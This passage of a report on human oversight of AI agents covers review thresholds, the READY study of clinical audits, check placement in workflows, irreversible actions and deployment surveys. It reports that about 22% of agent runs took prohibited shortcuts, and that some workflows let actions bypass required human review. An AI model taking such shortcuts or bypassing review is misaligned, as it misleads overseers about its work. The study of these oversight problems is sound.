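In Munim and colleagues' study, the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one set of villages gave 98.7% on new ones. LoMASA missed its target in a similar way, with a 10.6% error rate in the test against a target of 10%. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes tends to select one that passed partly by luck. Munim and colleagues reduced this problem with a stricter threshold that allowed for chance. It reached 99.2% accuracy in the new villages, but the share of pages that qualified for a quick check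 fell from 70% to 55%.

Unlike Liu and Du's, this study timed people doing the work. Four operators checked drafts about three times as fast as they typed the records by hand, and were at least as accurate. Even index pages that needed a full check took about a third of the typing time, so much of the saving came from having a draft at all.

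## READY: setting how much human review an agent needs

LoMASA's thresholds limit errors among the answers the model settles, but not among the quotes that go to people, who also make mistakes. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method the company Scale AI published in September 2026, sets one target for the agent and its reviewers together and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested it on 16 agent systems that audit hospital records.

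### How reliable are the agent and its reviewers together?

In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence in the result. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the result stands. Otherwise, a person reviews the case and settles it. Let c be coverage, a the agent's accuracy on the cases it settles alone, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

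R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

(In the earlier rule for deferring a step, c stood for the burden of having a person handle it. Here it is coverage.)

Suppose two agents are each right on 72.5% of cases, people review 30% of each agent's cases, and reviewers get 95% of those right. If the first agent's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, it is still right on 72.5% of the cases it keeps, and R is 0.70 × 0.725 + 0.30 × 0.95, or about 79%. If the second agent's confidence predicts this well enough that it is right on 80% of the cases it keeps, R is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 84.5%. People would have to review 53% of the first agent's cases to reach 84.5%.

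This comparison makes the second agent look better than it is, because its low-confidence cases are probably harder for people too. But it would keep its advantage as long as its reviewers' success rate stayed above 77.5%.

### Choosing a policy and testing it

READY has four stages:

1. Run the agent on representative cases with known answers, and record each result and the agent's confidence.
2. On half of the cases, calculate R for every possible threshold and choose the cheapest policy that meets the target.
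3. Freeze that policy.
4. Apply it to the other half of the cases, and check whether the results support the target.

The agent runs on every case, whether or not a human reviews it. If a run costs k, a review costs r, and a share c of cases skips review, the average cost per case is k + r(1 − c). When k and r are constant, the cheapest policy is the one with the least review.

As with the land-record thresholds in Bangladesh, the threshold that does best on one set of cases may have done so by chance. To allow for this, Chatrath and colleagues required each policy to beat its target by five percentage points in stage 2. They tried 31 targets on each of the 16 systems. With the margin, 95% of the resulting policies passed the final test, compared with 46% without it. A deployer whose policy fails can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases, because those cases are no longer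 unseen.

If the deployer later changes only the target, they can choose a new policy from the saved results. A new model or new tools could change what the agent does, so the deployer has to run the cases again.

### Sixteen systems and 750 clinical audits

The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 25 kinds of audit, with 30 cases each, built from the anonymised records of one American medical centre. The agent searches a patient's record and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The last two are correct answers when the record can't settle the question. For READY, Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose thresholds and the other 375 to test them.

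On the first half, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, but Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.60. With a target of 76% and an assumed reviewer success rate of 90%, both systems passed the final test. GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, so GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

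An agent that is cheaper to run can therefore cost more to deploy. In CliniCARE-Bench, an average run cost $0.73 with GPT-5.4 and $0.92 with Sonnet 5. If a review cost $20, the total per case would be about $8.57 with GPT-5.4 and $6.84 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2.

The two systems were equally accurate only on the first half of the cases. The published breakdown by verdict implies that on the second half, Sonnet 5 got 282 of 375 right (75%) and GPT-5.4 got 260 (69%). This gap contributed to Sonnet 5's better final reliability (85.6%, compared with 82.8%), but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 needed more review, because the thresholds were already fixed.

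Chatrath and colleagues also picked this pair because the two had similar accuracy but different ranking ability, and with 375 cases, part of the 0.08 gap in AUROC could be luck. Sonnet 5 still did better on the unseen cases, but by a smaller margin. It was right on 84% of the cases it kept and 55% of those it sent for review, compared with 78% and 56% for GPT-5.4.

Of the 111 cases that Sonnet 5 sent to clinicians, 61 already had correct verdicts. Clinicians with a 90% success rate would get about 100 right, a gain of 39, so each extra correct verdict takes almost three reviews. On average, the reviews are worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth the effort of about three reviews.

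### The lower bound and the minimum reviewer success rate

A system that reaches 85.6% on 375 cases might do worse on the next 375. READY therefore compares the target with a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for chance variation.

Sonnet 5 settled 264 of the unseen cases alone and got 221 right, or 83.7%. The 95% lower bound on that accuracy is 79.5%. If the true accuracy were any lower, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Using 79.5% in the formula gives

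0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826

The bound of 82.6% is above the 76% target, so the policy qualifies. But the bound allows for chance only in the agent's results. The calculation treats the 90% figure for reviewers as certain, although it is an assumption.

To show how much depends on that assumption, READY also reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy would still qualify. If Y is the target and a₋ is the lower bound on the agent's accuracy, this minimum is

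(Y − c·a₋) / (1 − c)

For Sonnet 5, that is (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795) / 0.296, or about 68%. For GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%. A hospital can measure its own reviewers and compare the result with this figure.

The table shows nine of the 16 systems at the 76% target. The columns for accuracy alone and AUROC come from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases reviewed | Lower bound on R | Minimum reviewer success |
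|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.65 | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
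| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 72.5% | none |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only with a person reviewing every case. It gave just five different confidence values, and no threshold that left any cases unreviewed met the target plus the margin.

GLM-5.2 was the only system to fail. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it settled 89% of cases alone, and the lower bound on its accuracy was too low. Even with perfect reviewers, its lower bound on R would have been about 73.6%, because people reviewed too few cases to make up for the agent's errors.

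Accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across the 16 systems, with a correlation of −0.12. A better AUROC also doesn't guarantee less review at a particular target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had the better AUROC, yet Qwen needed almost twice as much review. Many of its cases had the same stated confidence, so any threshold would either accept them all or send them all to review, and its reliability overshot the target by 11 points. Reviewing a random portion of the tied cases would avoid such a large overshoot, but Chatrath and colleagues didn't consider it.

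### Reviewer success was assumed

Nobody reviewed the cases that the policies sent to people, and the results depend heavily on the assumed 90% success rate. Chatrath and colleagues chose new thresholds for several assumed rates, keeping the target at 76%.

| Assumed reviewer success | Sonnet 5 cases reviewed | GPT-5.4 cases reviewed | Systems that send every case to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
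| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 0 |

Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is 27 percentage points if reviewers are right 80% of the time, but less than two points if they are always right.

For CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians judge a sample of cases, and the clinicians' verdicts matched the benchmark's on 64 of 70 (91%). That seems to support the 90% assumption, but the sample covered all kinds of cases, while READY sends people the ones the agent is unsure about. The benchmark's verdicts mostly come from a majority vote of three AI models. On the sampled cases where one model had dissented, clinicians matched the majority on only 18 of 24 (75%). When two clinicians judged the same 25 cases, they agreed with each other on 80%.

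The clinicians also worked from the three models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so none of these figures directly measures how well a person would check one agent's audit. But they suggest that 90% is optimistic for the difficult cases. If the true rate were 75%, only five of the 16 original policies would still qualify, including Sonnet 5's but not GPT-5.4's.

The same figures give reason to doubt the answer key. The three models' votes split two to one on 183 of the 750 cases. If clinicians would reject a quarter of those majority verdicts, as they did in the sample, about 6% of the benchmark's answers are open to dispute.

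A constant h is also a simplification, because a person's chance of being right varies from case to case. A clinician may know something about a patient that isn't in the record. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system without this information can't fully predict when the clinician would do better. READY's threshold uses only the agent's confidence, so it may send a clinician cases that the clinician is more likely than the agent to get wrong. Review can then make results worse, as it did when physicians edited AMIE's diagnoses.

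### How modest is a 76% target?

A reliability target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. The target is barely above the 75.7% that the three best systems achieved without review on the first half of the cases, and far below the 90% that the study assumes clinicians would achieve by reviewing everything. A hospital might accept 76% for a first pass that picks out records for closer study, but probably not for a final finding about a patient's care.

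The policies exceeded the target, partly because of the five-point margin. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the qualifying systems had estimated reliabilities of 80% to 87%. The savings in human review shrink quickly as the target rises. With an 80% target, people had to review 41.6% of cases for Sonnet 5 and 59.2% for GPT-5.4. With an 85% target, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people. No policy could exceed 90% reliability, because that was the assumed limit for the human reviewers.

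These results count any correct verdict as a success, however the agent reached it. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter definition that also rules out prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. About 22% of runs contained at least one shortcut or similar defect. Under this definition, Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, so the gap between them halved. Both systems qualify for deployment under the stricter definition according to the paper's results, although its text says neither does.

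R also weights all errors equally, even though missing a kidney injury may be more serious than reporting one that didn't happen. READY allows a separate limit on severe errors, but the audit study didn't use one.

### One confidence score for a five-step audit

One of the 25 audits asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The answer depends on blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are failing. The agent has to complete five steps:

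- **Baseline:** find the patient's normal creatinine level, which is the lowest reading from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, use the reading at admission. If that is missing too, use an estimate for patients with chronic kidney disease.
- **Scan time:** establish when the scan took place, which may be hours after a doctor ordered it.
- **Later readings:** find every creatinine reading from the 48 hours after the scan.
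- **Dialysis status:** check whether the patient is on long-term dialysis, because creatinine then doesn't reflect how well the patient's own kidneys work.
- **Clinical rule:** answer yes if any later reading is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline, provided that dialysis or kidney failure doesn't rule out using these thresholds.

Suppose a patient's creatinine was 1.0 six months ago, 1.4 at admission and 1.5 after the scan. The correct baseline is 1.0, so the rise is 0.5 and the answer is yes. If the agent misses the old reading and uses 1.4, it finds a rise of only 0.1 and answers no, even if it does the other four steps perfectly.

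The agent gives a single confidence level for the whole audit. If its confidence is high, the audit is accepted without review, including the wrong baseline. If its confidence is low, a clinician receives the whole case without being told which step was doubtful, and may spend most of their time confirming readings that the agent found correctly.

The agent's steps probably differ in reliability. In CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians label the errors in reports from the three models that produced the answer key. Misapplied criteria made up 38% of the labels in one sample and 53% in another, while missed evidence made up 24% in both. These labels cover all kinds of audits, but the published accuracy for the kidney audit (77% on average, 83% for Sonnet 5 and 73% for GPT-5.4) covers only the final verdict.

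High confidence can also hide a failure between two steps. In another audit, nobody had tested a fluid sample, so the record couldn't show whether a patient with liver disease had an abdominal infection. The correct answer was "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that an important possibility hadn't been investigated, but still answered no with 88% confidence. A clinician asked to check only whether the evidence was sufficient could have corrected that answer without repeating the search.

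A single threshold is coarse even for deciding which finished audits to review. Across all systems in the second half of the READY study, average confidence was 89% for both "yes" and "no" verdicts, but "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "no" verdicts 66%. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a policy that sends every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but averaged across all targets, it sent slightly fewer cases to review than the ordinary policy (48.9%, compared with 53.0%).

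Accuracy differed even more between kinds of audit. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.4 got 97% of cases right when judging whether end-of-life care matched the patient's documented goals, but 27% when auditing pneumonia severity. With 30 cases per audit, these rates are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be luck. A hospital that set one average target for both could meet it even if the agent got many pneumonia audits wrong. Setting a separate target for each kind of audit would take many more test cases.

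### Why saved runs can't test help during a run

READY's general method also covers people who step in before the agent has finished, for example to approve an action or correct a mistake. The clinical study tested only the review of finished cases, which is much easier to evaluate.

A person reviews a case only after the agent has finished it, so moving the threshold changes who settles the case but not what the agent did. Chatrath and colleagues could therefore run 16 systems once on each of 750 cases and use those 12,000 saved runs to compare any number of thresholds.

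Suppose a clinician checks the baseline during the audit and changes it from 1.4 to 1.0. The agent might then apply the rule correctly, search for other old readings, or keep using 1.4 in its calculation. The saved run shows only what it did without the correction. To measure the correction's effect, the deployer has to run the agent again with a person, or a realistic simulation of one, stepping in. Each new policy needs its own runs, because an earlier or later correction could make the agent act differently.

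There is an exception when fixed code performs all the remaining steps. If someone corrects the discount in a LoMASA quote, the code can recalculate the margin without rerunning the agent. Most of the kidney audit doesn't work this way, because the agent decides what to look up next.

Many deployed agents already get human help during a run, so it is important to test agents with that help. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of practitioners, reports that 68% of the agents in use or on trial carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of agents with help during a run to future work.

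### How many companies let agents act without review?

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of companies already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already skipped human review for certain low-risk agents or changes, relying on automated tests alone. Another 24% were building systems to allow this within a year, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

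The article's headline figure, which fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, combines companies that already allow unreviewed changes with those that only plan to. The 140 respondents in August were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and 53% of them made the final decisions on buying AI. July's respondents were a separate group. In an earlier wave of the survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, the combined figure was about two-thirds. Such large changes within a few months are probably partly due to differences in who answered, although the figure also fell between July and August among final decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%.

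An older survey found much less trust, but its question was broader. Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes autonomously, based on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. A company could let an agent make a small software change and still not trust it with a core process, so the two surveys don't show how trust has changed.

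In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. Plumb doesn't report how often such failures happened, so a company with one failure in hundreds of releases counts the same as a company where failures are routine.

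## A model of where to place human checks in a workflow

In READY's clinical study, people reviewed a case only after the agent had finished every step. A check partway through can catch an error before later steps build on it, but it takes a person's time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off. In the model, the cheapest way to divide a sequence of steps between a worker and an AI system sometimes gives the AI a step at which it usually fails.

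### Three ways to complete a step

In the model, a worker can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or leave it to AI unchecked as part of a chain. A chain is a series of consecutive AI steps in which the worker checks only the last output. For example, AI might find data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist might check only the report.

The model counts the worker's time and nothing else. If the last output of a chain is wrong, AI starts the chain again and repeats it until the output passes. Let v be the cost of one check at the last step, and q₁ to qₙ the chances that AI succeeds at each step. An attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the product of those chances, so the expected cost is

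v / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to a chain doesn't add a check. It only makes each attempt more likely to fail.

The formula relies on strong assumptions: steps fail independently, every attempt has the same chance of success, the final check catches every error, the check takes the same time however long the chain is, and a failed attempt does no harm.

### Why AI can get a step at which it usually fails

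Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The costs can be read as minutes of a worker's time.

| | By hand | One check | AI succeeds | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step, considered separately, goes to whichever of the worker or AI takes less of the worker's time, the worker does steps 1 and 2 and AI does step 3. The total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps with one check at the end, the expected total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes, because AI needs 3.9 attempts on average and each takes four minutes of the worker's time.

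Giving step 2 to AI saves time, even though AI fails at it in 70% of attempts and the worker could do it in six minutes. When AI does step 2, nobody has to check step 1 separately, whereas if the worker does step 2 by hand, the chain ends at step 1 and the worker has to spend 25 minutes either doing or checking that step. A rule applied to each step by itself, like the earlier rule for deferring a step, would miss this saving.

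But the result depends on the model's restriction that workers never build on unchecked AI output. In practice, people often do. For example, an employee in the refund shop might judge an exception using an order record that the agent found. Suppose AI does step 1, the worker does step 2 correctly without checking step 1, AI does step 3, and the worker checks the final output. Each attempt takes 6 + 4 = 10 minutes and succeeds 85.5% of the time, so the expected time to succeed is 11.7 minutes. This is faster than giving AI all three steps, unless understanding step 1's output adds more than 3.3 minutes to the worker's job.

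So the example is a good argument against judging each step in isolation, but a weaker argument for giving AI the step it does badly.

### How the order of steps changes the plan

The same steps can take longer in one order than in another. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes a person 8 minutes to do, or 6 to check if AI does it, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes a person 6 minutes to do, or 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time.

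An easy step on its own takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly more than by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, any chain includes a hard step, which makes it too unreliable to be worthwhile. The worker therefore does everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, which takes 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes. The hard steps add 12 minutes, so the total is about 24.2 minutes.

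The steps in many workflows can't be reordered much. For example, a shop can't pay a refund before calculating it. Where the order is flexible, grouping the steps that AI does well lets one human check cover several of them.

Finding the cheapest plan for a long workflow looks difficult, because 20 steps can form more than 500,000 different groupings. But the calculation can proceed one step at a time. Let C(k) be the lowest cost of completing the first k steps. Step k is either manual or the end of a chain, so C(k) is the smaller of

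- C(k − 1) plus the cost of doing step k by hand
- the lowest value, over every possible starting point, of the cost of everything before the chain plus the cost of the chain itself

For 20 steps, this takes about 230 comparisons. A deployer would still need to measure the time and success rate for every step.

### Does AI use cluster in real workflows?

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people already use AI as the model predicts. Their main dataset was O*NET, the standard American database of occupations and their tasks, from which they used 872 occupations and about 18,000 tasks. They counted a task as an AI task if Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, showed people using Claude for it. By this measure, 13% of the tasks were AI tasks.

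O*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence. Their second dataset, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, has 13,482 steps in 525 groups, already in order because the center's members document business processes as people perform them. It has no information about AI, so the researchers copied each step's label from the most similar O*NET task. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and the researchers treated the rest as manual.

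| Prediction | O*NET occupations | Documented business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in unbroken series | Average length 1.45, longer than in random orderings | Average length 1.16, against 1.09 in random orderings |
| A step is more likely to use AI if the step beside it does | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 after controls | Too few cases to test |
| Workflows with scattered AI-suitable steps use less AI | No clear effect (−0.01 to −0.09) | Less AI use (−0.26 to −0.35) |

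The last row shows how many standard deviations AI use changes when scatter rises by one standard deviation. The controls in the middle row compare tasks within similar occupations or within the same type of activity. With those controls, steps two places away made almost no difference.

The O*NET results depend on how accurate the language model's ordering is. Demirer and colleagues tested it on 345 business processes with a documented order. GPT-5-mini ordered 70% of neighbouring pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases. On computer logs from eight real processes, such as collecting traffic fines, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly, but accuracy on pairs with a clear order ranged from 96% for traffic fines to 49% for domestic travel claims. The model often misread the logs' terse labels. In the travel claims, it interpreted "Request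 Payment" as the employee's first request, but the label referred to an instruction near the end of the process.

The scatter result has a different weakness, because its size depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be before the researchers copy a label. Without controls, a small change in that threshold moved the estimate from −0.63 to −0.11, although the estimate stayed negative at every threshold they tried.

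The evidence fits the model, but it provides little information about chains. An average length of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the series were a single step. The conversations also don't show whether anyone handed several steps to AI at once, or where they checked the results. Neighbouring tasks may simply resemble each other, and Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal effects. They also did not test whether a chain with one check produces good work.

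### If the final check misses errors

In the model, the worker never accepts a wrong output. Suppose instead that each check catches 90% of failed attempts and accepts every good one, and that the worker's manual steps are always correct.

When AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds 25.65% of the time and fails 74.35% of the time. The worker mistakenly accepts a tenth of the failures, and so accepts 25.65% + 7.4% = 33.1% of all attempts. About 22% of the accepted outputs (7.4 / 33.1) are wrong. When AI does only step 3, 10% of attempts fail, and about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

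| Plan | Minutes per accepted output | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, check at the end | 35.4 | 1.1% |
| AI does all three, check at the end | 12.1 | 22% |
| AI does all three, checks after steps 2 and 3 | 18.5 | 4% |
| AI does steps 1 and 3, worker does step 2, check at the end | 11.5 | 1.7% |

The same check works much worse on the full chain because the worker has to review far more failed attempts and could miss any of them. To get the full chain's error rate down to 1.1%, the worker would have to catch 99.6% of failures.

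Weak checking also looks efficient to a manager who tracks only time. The full chain takes 15.6 minutes with perfect checks but 12.1 with 90% checks, because the worker stops as soon as a wrong output gets past a check.

The full chain saves about 23 minutes compared with the first plan but raises the error rate by 21 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if each wrong output takes up less than about 109 minutes of the worker's time. The last plan in the table avoids this tradeoff because the person does the step where AI usually fails.

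The 4% figure for two checks assumes that the final check covers all three steps, that it misses errors independently of the first check, and that a rejected output sends the work back to the start. The second assumption may fail if the same person does both checks, because they could easily overlook the same error twice. If the final check never caught an early error that the first had missed, about 21% of accepted outputs would be wrong.

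Better AI can lead to more wrong outputs. Demirer and colleagues show how the plan that takes the least worker time changes as AI improves at a two-step workflow, which has the same manual and checking times as steps 2 and 3 above. At first, the worker does the hard step and AI does the easy one. Once AI's success rate reaches about 42% on the hard step and 92% on the easy one, having AI do both in a chain takes less worker time. If checks catch 90% of errors, this switch raises the share of wrong outputs from under 1% to about 14%. A company that recalculates its plan for each new model should therefore recalculate the error rate too.

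### Failures that repeat

Agents' errors often cluster in the same runs, but this makes fairly little difference in the three-step example. No matter how the failures are related, all three steps succeed together in 15% to 30% of attempts. With perfect checks, the full chain takes between 13.3 and 26.7 minutes, still less than 35.4.

A more serious problem is that a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. In the model, AI has a 30% chance of getting step 2 right on every attempt, even after a failure. But AI might always succeed on 30% of cases and always fail on the other 70%, much as some agents in the Princeton study failed the same airline tasks in every run. The worker could then keep rejecting outputs for that 70% without ever getting a correct one.

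A sensible worker would give up and do the job another way. Trying the chain once and falling back on the 35.4-minute plan if it fails takes 4 + 0.74 × 35.4 = 30.4 minutes on average, which reduces the saving from 20 minutes to 5. Before relying on repeated attempts, a deployer should run the agent several times on the same cases to see whether it succeeds on cases it failed at first.

### Checks that take longer as chains grow

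The model assumes the final check takes four minutes, whether it covers one step or three. Checking step 1 directly takes 25 minutes, so the final check has to reveal errors in step 1 without repeating that work. This is plausible in software, where a failing test can expose a mistake made much earlier, but less so in the kidney audit, where the wrong baseline leads to an ordinary-looking "no". If the worker had to check all three steps at the end, each attempt would take 25 + 3.5 + 4 = 32.5 minutes and the whole chain would take 127 minutes.

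A long chain of steps may also hide where an error happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short summary of many steps can hide where the agent took the decisive action.

An experiment with people suggests that checks do get slower. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total time this takes. Unlike Demirer and colleagues' model, it includes the time spent finding the error and waiting for the agent, and it keeps the correct steps.

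They then tested checks placed by the model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Each check took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every task in the main comparison contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that usually gets everything right. Zhou and colleagues measured only time, and left mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

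### Irreversible actions

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. That assumption is reasonable if step 2 drafts an email, but if step 2 sends the email, the customer would get an average of between two and three wrong messages before the worker accepted the result.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund paid to the wrong customer may meet the first condition, because the shop knows what it paid, but it fails the other two, because the customer already has the money and might not return it.

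Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from AI, Sufi rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did and six as easier.

Successfully undoing an agent's action can still destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that another person had made since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before, but destroyed a row that someone had added later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio that depends on a task's tools and is known before the task begins. This ratio could help with planning, but it can't account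 for what other people will do before the agent's mistake is discovered. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out a specific sequence of recovery actions and lets the approver inspect it before the agent acts.

Checks before hard-to-reverse actions can still cause frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked the agent. The rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable, their rules would have stopped that action for approval every time, while the simpler rule would have stopped it in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

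An approval step also has to cover every route to the action. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that searches the map of a workflow before deployment for routes that bypass a required human review. Missing reviews were common in the 18 workflows it was tested on. The program can show that a person must approve a payment, but not that the information the person sees is true.

### When an intermediate check is worth its cost

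Suppose an intermediate check divides a chain into two parts. The steps before the check all succeed with probability A, and those after it with probability B. The intermediate check costs u, a final check of the later part alone costs v, and a final check of the whole chain costs w. If the checks catch every error, a single final check has an expected cost of w/(AB), while two checks cost u/A + v/B. The intermediate check saves time when

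uB + vA < w

For a check after step 2 in the three-step example, the left side is 3.5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.285 = 4.29. A single final check takes 4, so it is slightly faster. But if checking all three steps took 8% longer than checking step 3 alone, the intermediate check would save time. The increase in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was much larger than 8%.

Checks after reliable steps rarely save time this way. In the refund workflow, the agent finds the record, reads the policy and calculates the amount correctly 97% of the time. Suppose it then judges the exception correctly 70% of the time, and the final check takes the same time whether or not there was an earlier one. A separate check of the first three steps would save time only if it took less than about 4% of the time the final check takes.

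If checks miss some errors, an intermediate check can be worthwhile even when it takes extra time. With 90% checks that miss errors independently, the second check in the three-step example adds 6.4 minutes and lowers the share of wrong outputs by 19 percentage points. That check is justified if avoiding a wrong output is worth more than about 34 minutes of the worker's time.

Success rates alone don't show which steps most need a check, because later steps may repair some errors and magnify others. *Sherlock* (2025) inserts faults at different steps to find where the workflow is most vulnerable, then places automated checks there. The paper reports that even automated verification can multiply costs by as much as 53 on a coding benchmark.

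The effort required for a second person to check the work also depends on where it changes hands. Demirer and colleagues point out that a handover is easiest when the work has reached a self-contained stage, such as a finished design. A reviewer who starts halfway through a calculation has to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

Before an irreversible action, the possible loss matters more than the time saved. Let p be the chance that everything so far is right, d the share of errors the check catches, and L the loss that nobody can recover. If fixing a caught error costs little, a check that costs c is worthwhile when

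c < (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose an employee who judges exceptions with 98% accuracy has judged this one, and the agent is about to pay. The chance of an error in the record, policy, amount or judgment is about 4.9%. If a colleague's review costs $20 and catches 90% of errors, it is worthwhile when a wrong payment would cost more than about $450. For smaller refunds, the shop could have the first employee confirm the customer and the amount while judging the exception. That wouldn't catch the employee's own misjudgments, but it would take only a few seconds and happen before the agent pays.

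## Experiments on how people adjust their trust after seeing errors

Human checks on an agent work best when people look hardest at the steps where it is weakest. An employee who sees the refund agent misjudge an exception should watch its next exception closely, but has little reason to start redoing its order lookups. Experiments suggest that people can only partly separate their trust in an agent by task. Their opinion of its work on one task affects how much they trust it on the next, and they often don't notice the errors that should change their trust.

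### One faulty gauge among sound ones

Psychologists studied this question before language models existed, using people who monitor several automated instruments at once. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes two reactions to a failure. If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features.

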